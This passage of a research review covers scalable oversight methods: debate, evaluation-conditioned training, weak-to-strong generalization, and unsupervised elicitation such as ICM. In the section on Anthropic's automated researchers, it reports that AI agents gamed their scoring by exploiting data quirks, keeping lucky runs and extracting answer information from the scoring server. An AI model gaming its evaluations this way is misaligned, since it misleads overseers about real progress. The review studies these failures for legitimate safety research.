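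The estimates extend straight lines fitted to existing models, and the debate figure assumes that the two debaters really oppose each other. Even so, a method that fails about half the time under these assumptions would be a poor safeguard on its own.

### Training under several qualities of oversight

Debate is meant to give a model better feedback, whereas evaluation-conditioned training uses flawed feedback and includes a description of its flaws. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (August 2026), Harris, Corra and colleagues attached a description of the evaluator to every training example. When they used the trained model, they described a better evaluator than any used in training. They hoped the model already had some idea of what a good evaluator would want, and that training would teach it to act on the description.

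In their first experiment, they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on political writing with a progressive or conservative slant, and labelled each example with its slant. They then asked the model for writing that would satisfy an unbiased evaluator. It was even-handed on 64.8% of paired political questions, compared with 49.8% for a model trained on the same texts without labels. A model trained with randomly shuffled labels scored 49.4%, so the extra text in the prompt was not enough by itself. The labels undid only part of the harm from the slanted data, since the original model had scored 82.0% before this training. The researchers also used one Claude model to write the training texts and a closely related one to grade the results, which may have made the method look more effective than it is.

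The second experiment dealt with flattery. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model had to say whether a user had added two one-digit numbers correctly. Rejecting a wrong sum earned 1 point. Approving it earned between 0.5 and 1.5 points, depending on the evaluator's labeled suggestibility. The labels ran from 33% to 100% in training and were set to 0% for the final test. Wrong approvals fell from 47.9% without labels to 21.6% with them, and accuracy rose from 51.5% to 73.8%. These are averages over nine training runs, and the method worked in six and failed in three.

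The scoring makes this a fairly easy test. Approving a wrong sum earned 1 point on average, the same as rejecting it, so a model without the labels gained nothing by changing. When the label was below about 67%, honesty earned more points. The model with labels had therefore received plenty of good supervision and only had to extend the pattern to 0%, and it could presumably add all along.

Harder uses would require the model to act on a label that describes an imaginary evaluator. The model might instead treat labels as clues to who is really grading it, and ignore such a label. Harris and colleagues consider this possible but expect descriptions to have some influence. They also argue that people can describe the faults in their feedback more easily than they can remove them. That is plausible for known faults such as political slant, but people cannot describe mistakes they have not noticed.

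### Hidden texts and superhuman models

Hiding a story from the judge creates a gap in information, which a debater can close by quoting the decisive sentence, since the judge can understand it as well as the debater does. A gap in understanding is harder to close, because a person who cannot follow a proof may gain little from seeing the line with the mistake. In the 2024 tests by Kenton and colleagues, even weak judges did best when they read the text themselves. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that their method relied on verified quotations, without which a dishonest debater could have made up a different story.

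The tests with a hidden story still resemble some real problems. A programmer may be able to understand any part of a large program but have no time to read all of it, and a model that points to the right part would help. These tests are weaker evidence about supervising a model that reasons in ways its supervisors cannot follow. The tests with nothing hidden are better evidence about that case, but their results are much less consistent. Human judges reached 88% accuracy with a hidden story but only 57.6% on the unfamiliar science, although the questions and debaters also differed.

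All of these experiments also had an answer key or experts to provide one. A method that fails under these conditions is unlikely to work on a model that surpasses the experts, but success is weaker evidence that a method will work on such a model. Michael and colleagues point out that their dishonest debaters may have missed strategies that a more capable debater would find. If so, the judges scored well partly because the debaters missed those strategies, and the experiment could not have detected this.

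People may be able to check some work that is beyond any single expert. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) proposes sending a difficult question to specialists who do not know the answer but can rule out an option in their own field. A cardiologist might be sure that a patient's problem is not the heart without knowing what it is. Many such judgements can be used to estimate a model's accuracy and to train it, but the method still needs someone who can recognise each wrong option.

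## Training a strong model with a weak supervisor

Weak-to-strong training relies on a strong model to learn a task despite its weak supervisor's mistakes, whereas debate and similar methods are meant to improve the supervisor's judgements. In weak-to-strong experiments, a small model, the teacher, takes the human supervisor's place and labels examples for a larger model, the student.

A method for training a strong model with a weak supervisor is only useful if it works on tasks and models other than those it was developed on, because nobody will be able to check a superhuman model's answers to see whether it worked. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that a team of AI agents had almost solved one version of this problem in five days. The company then tried one of the agents' methods on a production model, and it made no clear difference.

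### How a student can beat its teacher

Training pushes the student to reproduce its teacher's labels, including the mistakes. If the student did this perfectly, its PGR would be 0. Burns and colleagues expected this to happen with unlimited training data. But a real student trains on limited data and already has knowledge from pretraining that the teacher lacks.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (Shin, Cooper and Sala, 2024) gives a simple account of how training on a weak model's labels can help a strong model. As an invented example, suppose the task is to tell whether a film review is favourable. Some reviews contain plain words such as "dreadful", which a weak model can recognise. Others rely on irony, which only a strong model can follow, and some contain both. The weak model labels the mixed reviews correctly because of the plain words. A strong model trained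 on those labels can learn how the irony relates to the verdict. It can then judge reviews that contain only irony, on which the weak model does little better than guess.

Shin and his co-authors call the share of mixed examples the overlap density. If it is very low, the student may fail to learn the hard pattern and even get worse at the easy one. If it is high, the student does almost as well as if it had trained on correct answers. In their experiments, weak-to-strong training tended to produce gains when the overlap density was high.

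Some theorists have found that a student can improve on its teacher even without better knowledge. In *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), the teacher and student fit the same kind of linear model, and the student has too few labels to copy the teacher exactly. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) analyses simple two-layer networks. In the best case, the student's error shrinks as the square of the teacher's, so halving the teacher's error cuts the student's to a quarter. For other targets, or if training stops at a different time, the student gains less or nothing.

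Burns and colleagues measured the effect in language models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which used about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest. Their results depended heavily on the task.

| Task | What the model had to do | PGR with simple fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tests | Choose between two answers about ethics, common sense, sentiment and so on | Above 0.2 even with very weak teachers, and often above 0.5 for the largest students |
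| Chess puzzles | Find the best move | Near 0 with the weakest teachers, but sometimes above 0.4 when teacher and student were close |
| Reward modelling | Predict which chat answer a person would prefer | Usually about 0.1, and almost never above 0.2 |

Independent evidence from the language tests suggests that training brought out knowledge the models already had. For the largest models, a prompt with five correctly labelled examples often worked about as well as fine-tuning on correct answers, and the models could hardly have learned the subject from five examples.

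The poor result on reward modelling is the most worrying, because RLHF depends on a reward model. When the gap between teacher and student was large, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the data, as the student began to learn the teacher's mistakes. Only someone with the correct answers could have told when to stop training, as with the model that learned to fool its judge.

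To discourage copying, the OpenAI team added a second term, called a confidence loss, to the training objective. This term rewards the student for making confident predictions of its own, even where they contradict the teacher's labels. With the weakest teacher and the strongest student, it raised the median PGR on the language tests from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8, although it slightly hurt results when the student was small. No single remedy worked on every task. In chess, it helped to train a chain of models, each a little larger than its teacher. In reward modelling, the researchers first trained the student on the text of the chat answers without showing it which ones people preferred, which raised the PGR by roughly 0.1 to 0.2.

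### Nine agents working on one problem

Wen and colleagues later studied the problem at Anthropic. Two of the five, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Jan Leike, had also worked on the OpenAI study. The team wanted to know whether AI agents could do alignment research without supervision, and chose weak-to-strong training because a computer can score the result.

Their teacher was a Qwen chat model with 500 million parameters, and the student was a newer Qwen base model with 4 billion. Both were small enough that a training run took less than two hours. The researchers prepared three tasks: judging which of two chat answers people prefer, whether a solution to a math problem is correct, and whether a program is correct. Each task had two sets of test examples, one similar to the training data and one that was harder or came from a different source. For math, the second set came from the AIME, and for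 programming it had harder problems.

The human result to beat was the PGR of 0.23 that two of the researchers had reached on the chat task, after a week of tuning four known methods:

- training the student on all the teacher's labels
- training it only on the labels the teacher was confident about
- drawing out the student's own answers without using outside labels
- training the student to write critiques that help the teacher judge

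The team then started nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, each with its own workspace and access to a shared forum and code store. The workspaces did not contain the correct answers. Agents sent their predictions to a separate server, which returned a PGR. Each agent received a vague starting direction, such as giving some training examples more weight than others, and decided for itself what to try. After five days and a combined 800 hours of work, they reached a PGR of 0.97. The experiment cost about $18,000 in computing and model use, or $22 per hour of agent work.

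The agents did much better with different starting directions. Anthropic's announcement, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), reports that agents without them soon settled on similar ideas and reached only about three times the human score. Prescribing a fixed sequence of steps also made the agents less effective, because they could no longer run a quick test before committing to a full experiment.

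The comparison with people was unequal. The two researchers were tuning existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and started with the researchers' code. Some of the agents' methods were also quite simple. One first trains the student on the half of the examples where the teacher is most confident, then continues on all the examples at half the learning rate. This is a small change to the second method on the human list, yet its PGR was 0.68. The human score was therefore easy to beat, and much of the agents' advantage may have come from the number of variations they could try. Anthropic suggests that running many cheap experiments might make up for poor judgement about which ideas are promising.

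The agents also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. They exploited accidental patterns in the data, kept the luckiest of many random training runs, and extracted information about the correct answers from the scoring server. The researchers had not predicted these tricks. They disqualified the entries they caught, and used the chat task for the main search because it was the hardest to cheat on. But the agents could submit as often as they liked, so they could select methods that happened to suit the test examples. The best method's score of 0.97 therefore probably overstates how well it would do on new examples.

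### One of the methods, step by step

The method that Anthropic later tried on a production model combines the teacher's label with the strong model's own opinion, and gives the label less weight where the teacher seems unreliable. It takes its name, EM posterior, from expectation-maximisation, a statistical procedure that alternates between estimating unknown facts and updating the model used to estimate them. For the chat task it works as follows:

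1. Before any training, ask the strong model which of two answers, A or B, is better. Repeat the question with several wordings and with the answers in both orders, and record how strongly the model leans towards A or B each time. The average gives an initial probability that A is better.
2. For each pair of answers, record some clues about how far to trust the label. These are the teacher's confidence, the strong model's average opinion, how much that opinion changes with the wording, and whether the two models agree.
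3. Use the clues to estimate how often the teacher is wrong on pairs of this kind. There are no correct answers to compare with, so the method looks for the error rates that best explain the labels the teacher actually gave.
4. Combine the initial probability and the teacher's label using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in the light of evidence.
5. Adjust how sharp the resulting probabilities are, and train the strong model on them in place of the teacher's labels.
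6. Use the trained student's predictions to re-estimate the error rates and the probabilities, then train again. The method does this for two rounds.

The fourth step uses this formula:

probability that A is better = (p × a) ÷ (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

Here p is the strong model's initial probability that A is better, a is the chance that the teacher would give this label if A were better, and b is the chance that it would do so if B were better.

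Suppose the strong model gives A a 70% chance of being better, but the teacher chooses B. If the teacher is right 60% of the time on such pairs, then a is 0.4 and b is 0.6, and the formula gives A a 0.28 ÷ 0.46, or 61%, chance of being better. The method therefore still favours A, despite the teacher's choice. If the teacher is right 90% of the time, A's chance falls to 21% and the method favours B.

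The finished student answers without the teacher or any of these calculations. The method reached a PGR of 0.78 on the chat task. Another method, which relied even more on the strong model, reached 0.93. It searched the model's internal activity for a pattern that distinguishes better answers from worse ones, then adjusted the model to give confident answers that did not depend on the order of the two options.

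Wen and colleagues describe most of the agents' ideas as intuitive but call a few alien. Their example of an alien idea is Overlap Density, which trains the student only on the half of the labels that best fit the strong model's internal representation of the examples. It achieved a PGR of 0.75. Shin and colleagues had already published an idea with the same name and a similar purpose in 2024, although they calculated it differently, so this example is weak evidence that the agents were exploring ideas people would not have considered.

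### From chat answers to mathematics, code and Claude Sonnet 4

The researchers applied two of the best methods from the chat task to mathematics and programming, adjusting the settings for each task but not the methods. The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming, which was still about twice the best human result. The second reached 0.75 on mathematics but did worse than the weak teacher on programming. It depended heavily on the strong model's answers before training, which were much poorer for programming than for mathematics.

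The agents developed the best method on chat answers, so they almost certainly didn't build it around quirks of the mathematics problems. Its score of 0.94 on those problems is good evidence that it wasn't tied to one dataset. We can't infer that the method works on other models, because all three tasks used the same two models as teacher and student.

For the test on a different model, the team used Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's production training system. They applied the EM method to data about which chat answers people find helpful. The best version they tried improved the score on held-out examples by 0.5 points, which was within the range of random variation. (This is a change in the score itself, not a PGR, so it is not directly comparable with 0.97.)

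The company's announcement describes the method tested in production as the agents' most effective, but the technical write-up identifies it as the EM method, which scored well below the best method's 0.97. The test therefore shows that one good method failed to transfer, but not how the best one would have done.

Wen and colleagues suspect that they failed to elicit Sonnet 4's knowledge. They asked the base model to choose A or B in a single token, and its preferences were too weak to correct the teacher's labels. If the strong model has no preference, p is 50%, and the formula gives the choice of a teacher that is right 60% of the time a 60% chance of being correct. The method can then make labels less certain but cannot overrule them, so the student learns little beyond the teacher's labels. Wen and colleagues had not tried letting the model reason before choosing, which might have produced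 clearer preferences.

A less favourable explanation is that the agents found methods suited to their particular models and data. A news report in The Decoder, *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, gave this explanation as much prominence as the agents' success. Wen and colleagues largely accept it, writing that the agents' ideas tend to exploit structure specific to the original dataset and models. In a related paper, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) found that optimising for a single benchmark did not give a result that generalised.

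The two explanations overlap, because a method that needs clear first impressions from the strong model will fail wherever the model lacks them. This also fits the second method's failure on programming. The explanations differ in how easy the problem would be to fix. If letting Sonnet 4 reason first made its preferences informative and the gain appeared, the method would need only a better way of questioning the model. If its preferences became informative but the gain still did not appear, the method probably depended on something else about the original set-up.

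Harder test problems may not reveal that a method depends on accidental patterns in the data. In mathematics and programming, some methods that relied on such patterns also did well on the harder problems, because those problems contained the same patterns. Wen and colleagues recommend letting agents work on several datasets at once and then testing their ideas on entirely new ones. They also warn that ideas developed on small models may not suit large ones, or vice versa. For instance, methods based on reinforcement learning mostly failed on their small student but might work on a more capable one. The production test changed the model, the data and the training system together, so it cannot show which caused the failure.

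### When theory predicts that training will elicit knowledge

Theory might help to predict when a method will carry over. Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, analysed a simplified version of reward modelling. They represent each request and answer as a list of d numbers, which is a point in d-dimensional space. The correct reward is a sum with one part for each task, and each part depends on only one direction in this space. To learn a task, a network has to find that task's direction.

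The strong model in the analysis is a two-layer network. Pretraining has narrowed its search to an s-dimensional space that contains the right direction, but has not identified that direction. The weak model is a smaller network that has specialised in the task and learned a direction very close to the right one. The strong model generates inputs that lie almost entirely in the s-dimensional space, the weak model scores them, and the strong model trains on a transformed version of the scores.

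Awano and Suzuki prove that a fixed share of the strong model's neurons for that task will then line up closely with the right direction. Ignoring logarithmic factors, this takes about s^(3/2) steps, however large d is. In a simulation with 1,024 dimensions, of which 128 made up the smaller space, neurons with a suitable starting point reached an alignment of about 0.95 (1 is perfect) within 10,000 steps. Under ordinary fine-tuning on correct rewards, the neurons for the task had not converged after 20 million steps.

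This makes precise the claim that a weak teacher elicits latent knowledge. Pretraining narrows the space the strong model has to search, and the teacher's scores are enough to pick out the direction within it. This also suggests why Burns and colleagues got better results by training first on chat text without preference labels, since that step may have concentrated the strong model on the relevant part of the space.

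Weak-to-strong training can also preserve the strong model's other abilities. It leaves the directions for other tasks intact if those tasks have enough neurons compared with the target task, or count for little enough in the reward. Ordinary fine-tuning in the same network overwrites the directions that resemble the target. The advantage comes from the choice of inputs and the way the method transforms the scores, not from the weak teacher, and Awano and Suzuki think other kinds of training could probably avoid the loss too.

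The main theorem also guarantees less than Burns and colleagues observed. It guarantees only that the student's error on the target task will be no higher than roughly the weak model's. The student surpasses its teacher in the sense that it learns the task and keeps other abilities that the teacher never had. On many of OpenAI's tests, students were also more accurate than their teachers at the task the teachers had labelled.

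The proof also assumes that the inputs follow a bell-shaped distribution, that the reward for the target task is symmetrical about zero, and that the teacher is already accurate. It covers only the first layer of the network, so it does not show that the strong model's final scores for other tasks stay correct. Nobody knows whether Sonnet 4 and its preference data come close to meeting these conditions. Still, if a method fails to transfer, the theorem gives reason to check how far pretraining has already narrowed down the target and how accurate the teacher is.

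### From small models to human supervisors

A method that worked on every current model would still have to work when the supervisors are human and the students are superhuman. Burns and colleagues point out that today's results could look too good because future models will probably be very good at predicting what people say, and so may find it easy to copy human mistakes. The students in the experiments had no comparable practice in imitating the small models that supervised them, and larger students were less likely to repeat their supervisors' errors.

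The other difference is that the students' pretraining text probably included examples of people performing similar tasks. Superhuman knowledge may not be written down anywhere, and could be harder to draw out of a model. The OpenAI team began testing this with images. They used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to label pictures for a student, a newer model that had learned from images without any labels. The student did much better than AlexNet, so the effect does not require a student that has already seen examples of the task being done.

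Another obstacle is that calculating a PGR requires correct answers. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a paper from Britain's AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) observe that nobody can directly measure how well a method generalises to a task whose results they cannot evaluate. Agents would have to develop methods on tasks with known answers, and people would have to trust those methods on other tasks. Anthropic hopes to use general weak-to-strong methods this way to train agents to judge research that no program can score. That plan depends on the kind of transfer that was only partly successful on programming and did not appear on Sonnet 4.

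Bowkis and colleagues suggest practising on the kind of task used in sandwiching. The supervisors would then at least be humans, whose mistakes may be quite different from a small model's.

Companies already have some reason to pay for this research, because expert labels are expensive. Burns and colleagues note that aligning a model as strong as GPT-4 with much weaker supervision would already be convenient. But a company that wants cheaper labels can test each method on its own model and data and keep whichever works. It has less reason to pay for research into why a method works, which people would need to understand before relying on it where they could not test it.

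## Fine-tuning a model on labels it generates itself

In weak-to-strong training, the student model can learn its teacher's mistakes. Unsupervised elicitation uses no teacher. The model labels a set of examples itself, and researchers then fine-tune it on the labeled examples or include them in its prompt. Because nobody supplies the right answers, any improvement should come from knowledge the model already had.

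Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) introduced the best-known method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*. Most of them worked at Anthropic, including Collin Burns and Jan Leike, who had both been on OpenAI's weak-to-strong team. ICM is meant for training models on tasks that people cannot demonstrate or judge reliably. It searches for the set of labels that fit together best according to a base model.

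### Scoring a set of labels

ICM handles tasks with a few possible labels, such as marking a claim True or False. It gives each set of labels a score:

U = αP − I

P is the mutual predictability of the labels. For each example, the model is given all the other examples with their labels and assigns a probability to the one label that is hidden. P is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities, so it is never above 0. It is close to 0 when the model can easily predict each label from the rest, which suggests that the labels all express a single idea the model recognises.

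I is the number of contradictions between labels. People supply simple rules for finding them. For example, two different answers to a mathematics problem cannot both be right, and if reply A is better than reply B, then B is not better than A. Without such rules, the search might give every example the same label, which is easy to predict but useless. α sets how much weight predictability gets relative to contradictions.

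Suppose two sums each have two proposed answers, and we know that exactly one answer to each is right. The table compares four ways to label the claims, using invented probabilities and α = 1.

| | Correct | Mixed | Reversed | All True |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 + 25 = 42 | True | True | False | True |
| 17 + 25 = 32 | False | False | True | True |
| 38 + 46 = 84 | True | False | False | True |
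| 38 + 46 = 74 | False | True | True | True |
| Probability of each label, given the other three | 90% | 40% | 60% | 95% |
| P | −0.42 | −3.67 | −2.04 | −0.21 |
| I | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| U | −0.42 | −3.67 | −2.04 | −2.21 |

The correct labels do best. The mixed labels do worst because they follow no single pattern. The reversed labels do follow one, but they are harder to predict than the correct labels because the model has learned to associate "True" with correct sums. The all-True labels are the easiest to predict and rank below the correct ones only because they contain two contradictions.

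Wen and colleagues started with α = 50. At that value, a contradiction lowers the score no more than a drop of a few per cent in the probability of one label does, so the all-True labels in the table would score highest. ICM therefore also repairs contradictions directly as it searches.

### Searching for the best labels

Four claims have only 16 possible sets of labels, but the number doubles with every extra claim, and the training sets had more than 2,000 examples. ICM looks for a good set without trying them all:

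1. Give random labels to a few examples, usually eight, and repair any contradictions. With no labels at all, the model has too little context to understand the task. Random labels for every example often trap the search in a bad set.
2. Pick an example, which may be new or already labelled. Show the model the other labelled examples and choose the label it considers most likely.
3. If the new label contradicts another one, try every permitted combination for the two and keep the one with the highest U.
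4. Compare U before and after. If it has risen, accept the change. If it has fallen by some amount d, accept the change with probability e^(−d/T).

T, called the temperature, starts at 10 and falls during the search. A change that lowers U by 5 has a 61% chance of being accepted when T is 10 and less than a 1% chance when T is 1. So the search can leave a poor set of labels early on, and later it accepts little except improvements. Engineers call this kind of search simulated annealing.

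In the example above, suppose the search first labels both answers to 17 + 25 as True. The repair step compares the two permitted combinations and keeps True for 42. The search then picks 38 + 46 = 74, and the model, with only two examples, wrongly labels it True. The model later labels 84 True as well, which creates a contradiction, and the repair step changes 74 to False. The search repairs contradictions before it compares scores, so a correct label can displace a wrong one that it contradicts.

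### Results on benchmarks and on Claude

Wen and colleagues tested the method on Llama 3.1 base models. The table gives the accuracy of models that learned from different sources of labels.

| Task | Parameters | Reference labels (%) | Labels from GPT-4o (%) | ICM labels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this mathematics solution right? (GSM8K) | 8 billion | 78.1 (correct labels) | 75.1 | 77.0 |
| Is this answer true? (TruthfulQA) | 70 billion | 92.0 (correct labels) | 81.9 | 90.9 |
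| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? (Alpaca) | 70 billion | 65.5 (crowdsourced labels) | 65.2 | 68.0 |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 70 billion | 80.5 (correct labels) | 77.0 | 79.7 |

Training on ICM's labels scored within about a point of training on correct labels in mathematics and truthfulness. It scored higher than training on crowdworkers' labels in helpfulness, where each example was labeled by one worker. The researchers found these results suspiciously good and worried that they had accidentally trained on the answers, so they repeated the work from a file with the answers removed. One of them also reproduced the results on a Claude 3.5 Haiku base model with separate code.

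The blog posts come closest to the problem that ICM is meant to solve. Five hired annotators identified the blogger's gender correctly about 60% of the time, and the model did so about 80% of the time. The bloggers had stated their gender, so the researchers had an answer key that the annotators lacked, as in sandwiching.

The team then tried ICM on Claude 4 Sonnet, the model on which the AI agents' weak-to-strong method later made no clear difference. The base model labelled which reply in each of 5,000 pairs was more helpful, harmless and honest. The researchers trained a reward model on these labels and used it to train an assistant by reinforcement learning. On average, this assistant did as well as one whose reward model was trained on production-grade human labels. It was better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and code, where the researchers suspect that the human labels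 were especially good. A reward model built for Claude 4 Opus judged both assistants, so the comparison could not reveal any faults that it missed.

*Unsupervised elicitation of language models*, the LessWrong post that announced an earlier version of the work, reported that an ICM assistant based on the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku beat the one trained with human labels. On Sonnet, ICM no longer had this advantage, and its reward model was less accurate on average than the one trained on 5,000 human labels. This trend is discouraging for a method designed for superhuman models, but Wen and colleagues still expect ICM to work better than human labels once models surpass people at the tasks.

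ICM did have an advantage where human labels were scarce. On both Claude models, a reward model trained on 5,000 pairs that ICM had labelled beat one trained on 512 human labels.

### Why the labels work

It seems to matter that the labels make sense to the model as a set, and not only that most of them are correct. When the researchers made sets of labels that were as accurate as ICM's but had their errors in random places, models learned much less from them. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (Mahbub, Pei and Feng, 2026) reports the same result for using ICM to predict the opinions of different countries and political groups. On two sets of survey questions, coherent labels led to accuracy about eight points higher than equally accurate labels that did not fit together.

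ICM's elaborate search may not be necessary. In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues tried simpler methods on the same data. They measured how much each method closed the performance gap between asking a question alone and adding many correctly labelled examples to the prompt. Examples with random labels closed 53% to 93% of the gap, depending on the task, so much of the gain came from showing the model what kind of question to expect. Bootstrapping, which uses the model's answers from one round as examples in the next, closed 83% to 100% when contradictions were also repaired. It never calculates mutual predictability, but may favour it indirectly because each new label depends on earlier ones.

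These researchers could not reproduce ICM itself. On Alpaca, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%, although they used the original code and settings. Each step of the search queries the model about every example labelled so far, so the total computation grows with the square of the number of examples. Labelling 256 examples with ICM took hours on four high-end chips, whereas bootstrapping labelled 1,000 in about 40 minutes.

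They also found two faults in the original experiments. The prompts ended with a stray space, which led the model to predict a number instead of "True" or "False" and probably made the plain questions look harder than they were. The TruthfulQA result was also not fully unsupervised, because the rule for contradictions depended on the correct labels. The rule required answers to the same question to share a label if they were all true or all false. If the model identified one answer as false, the rule could force the correct label onto others that the model could not classify confidently.

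A model's own labels also stopped working as well as correct ones on larger training sets. When Shrivastava and colleagues went from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000, correct labels raised accuracy by roughly 10 points, while the unsupervised methods mostly gained nothing and some fell to nearly random guessing. They did not test ICM at this size. They suggest that large sets of correct labels teach the model something new. If so, a model's own labels can work as well as correct ones only when there are too few correct ones to teach it much.

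### Where the supervision comes from

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) argue in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* that a model can improve without new information because it already has the information from pretraining, and answering questions one at a time uses it badly. In their example, ketchup is the most popular sauce for fries, at 35%, and mayonnaise has 30%. Everyone who puts mayonnaise on fries also puts it on burgers, while the ketchup users split evenly between mustard and other sauces on burgers. Mayonnaise on both is therefore the most likely combination, although it is not the most likely answer to either question alone.

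They define the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of the answers' joint probability, which is closely related to ICM's P. They consider methods that penalise sets of answers for being improbable according to some model. They prove that the best worst-case guarantee of accuracy comes from using the model that best approximates the source of the true answers, and argue that in practice this is a pretrained model. The proof concerns a lower bound, and they acknowledge that it does not show that coherence works better than other methods in typical cases.

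One objection is that conspiracy theories can be coherent too. Qiu and colleagues answer that most of them conflict with facts in the pretraining data, so the model assigns them low probability. This answer is good for isolated falsehoods but weaker for common mistakes, because the training data will contain plenty of text that supports them.

Too much optimisation can also reduce accuracy. When Qiu and colleagues used a related search on school mathematics with a 1-billion-parameter model, accuracy started at 24.9%. In the most successful version, accuracy averaged 45.9% in the best round of each run but only 35.6% in the final round. As in weak-to-strong training, picking the best time to stop requires correct answers to check the model against.

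### Concepts the model does not have in mind

Wen and colleagues designed one task to make ICM fail. They had Claude write pairs of poems in which only one mentioned the sun, and counted the poem with the sun as better. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model was told only to judge which poem was better, and ICM did no better than chance. The preference is simple to state, but nothing in the instruction or the poems indicates it.

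ICM finds concepts that are salient to the model, and these need not be the ones people want. When a commenter on the LessWrong post ran a version of the method on everyday moral dilemmas, it separated restraint and self-care from assertiveness and risk-taking for a moral end. That is a real distinction, but it does not show which choice is right. Wen and colleagues accept that people still have to describe the task, or write the principles that a model should follow, and check that the model has understood them as intended.

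Moral judgement does seem to be salient to many models. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei applied ICM to four open models and got at least 81% agreement with crowdworkers' judgements of everyday behaviour. Questions about which outcome is more pleasant were harder, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama model reached only 60% on them, compared with 86% on everyday behaviour.

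The same project found that ICM made fewer biased mistakes about whether particular groups of people have human rights (4.1%, compared with 12.0% for the base models and 9.9% for chat models). However, the test rewards a model for affirming every right, so a method that sometimes drifts towards giving all examples the same label could do well on it without any moral understanding.

Some groups' views are also harder to elicit than others. With the largest model, Mahbub and colleagues predicted the majority opinion in 13 countries about as well from ICM's labels as from survey answers (71.7% against 71.2%). Nigeria was among the exceptions. Adding four real Nigerian answers to the questions about which the model was least certain raised accuracy by more than 30 points, to 70%, while four answers to randomly chosen questions raised it to only 42%. A few human answers can therefore help a lot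 if the model's uncertainty shows where they are needed, but choosing questions this way would not help where the model is confidently wrong.

### Three challenges

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that standard benchmarks may make unsupervised elicitation look better than it is. In the usual datasets, truth is the most noticeable difference between examples, true and false examples are about equally common, and every question has an answer. They built datasets that lacked each of these properties.

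They used bootstrapping as a substitute for ICM that needs less compute, and also tested several kinds of probe. A probe is a simple formula that uses a model's internal activity to score a claim for truth. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) looks for a formula that gives confident, opposite scores to "yes" and "no" as answers to the same question. Principal component analysis (PCA) uses the direction in which the model's activity for the two answers differs most. Easy-to-hard training fits a probe to easy questions with known answers, in the hope that it will work on harder ones. The easy questions here were about which of two numbers is larger.

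| Challenge | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Salient features other than truth | Choose the right mathematics solution when the prompt says that a professor agrees with one, picked at random | Most methods lost more than 10 points of accuracy |
| | Choose the right solution when one has extra punctuation | Most stayed within 5 points |
| | Choose the right solution when one is in a different tense | Most stayed within 2 points |
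| | Say whether a political statement is factually correct | All methods except groups of PCA probes followed political leaning more than truth |
| | Say whether a comment is sexually explicit | All except bootstrapping followed toxicity about as much or more |
| Unbalanced data | Detect malicious computer commands after training on 99% or 100% safe ones | Only easy-to-hard training scored above 0.75 |
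| Impossible tasks | Judge mathematics solutions mixed with political opinions | Every method was overconfident about the opinions |

The professor test is the most worrying for alignment, because it resembles a case in which a model knows both the truth and what people believe. A method that finds whichever is more salient may train the model to repeat people's mistakes. The prompts in the tests on political statements and comments named the feature the researchers wanted, so those results suggest that clear instructions are not enough.

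For the malicious commands, the score is the chance that a method ranks a random safe sequence above a random malicious one, so guessing scores 0.5. Unbalanced data did not affect easy-to-hard training, which never used it. That method scored 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter Llama model but only 0.67 with the 8-billion one. Imbalance did not always hurt the methods exposed to it, since on mathematics CCS and PCA did as well as usual or better when every training solution was wrong, though they did much worse when every one was right.

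The political opinions had no correct answer, so a good method would have scored them near the middle and given extreme scores only to the mathematics. Nearly all the variation in scores would then have come from the mathematics, but for every method the mathematics accounted for less than 60% of it. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), a summary of the work, reports that bootstrapping ended up marking all the politically liberal answers as correct. Other methods learned to distinguish mathematics from politics instead of truth from falsehood.

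### Two proposed remedies

One remedy combines unsupervised and easy-to-hard training. The unsupervised part is meant to find concepts that matter in the hard task, while the easy questions are meant to rule out concepts unrelated to truth. The other combines the scores of 128 or 256 probes, in case at least one tracks truth. Each probe is weighted by how closely its scores match the others' or by how well it performs on easy questions.

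Both remedies helped only sometimes. Groups of PCA probes avoided confusing politics with truth, but still confused toxicity with sexual content. On the malicious commands, neither remedy got above 0.75 when the training data were almost all safe, so both did worse than easy-to-hard training alone with the larger model. Neither fixed the overconfidence about political opinions.

Canavan and colleagues did not test ICM or any other method that fine-tunes the model, so ICM might perform better on these challenges than bootstrapping did. They also describe the mixture of mathematics and politics as unrealistic. But they could see these failures only because they had the correct labels. Unsupervised elicitation is most useful where nobody has correct labels, for example in detecting an AI system that breaks the law in ways people would not notice. In such cases, a method could follow the wrong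 feature without anyone knowing. Researchers can look for this weakness by planting misleading features in test data, but a real task may contain one that they did not think to test for.

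## Automated repair of ten alignment failures

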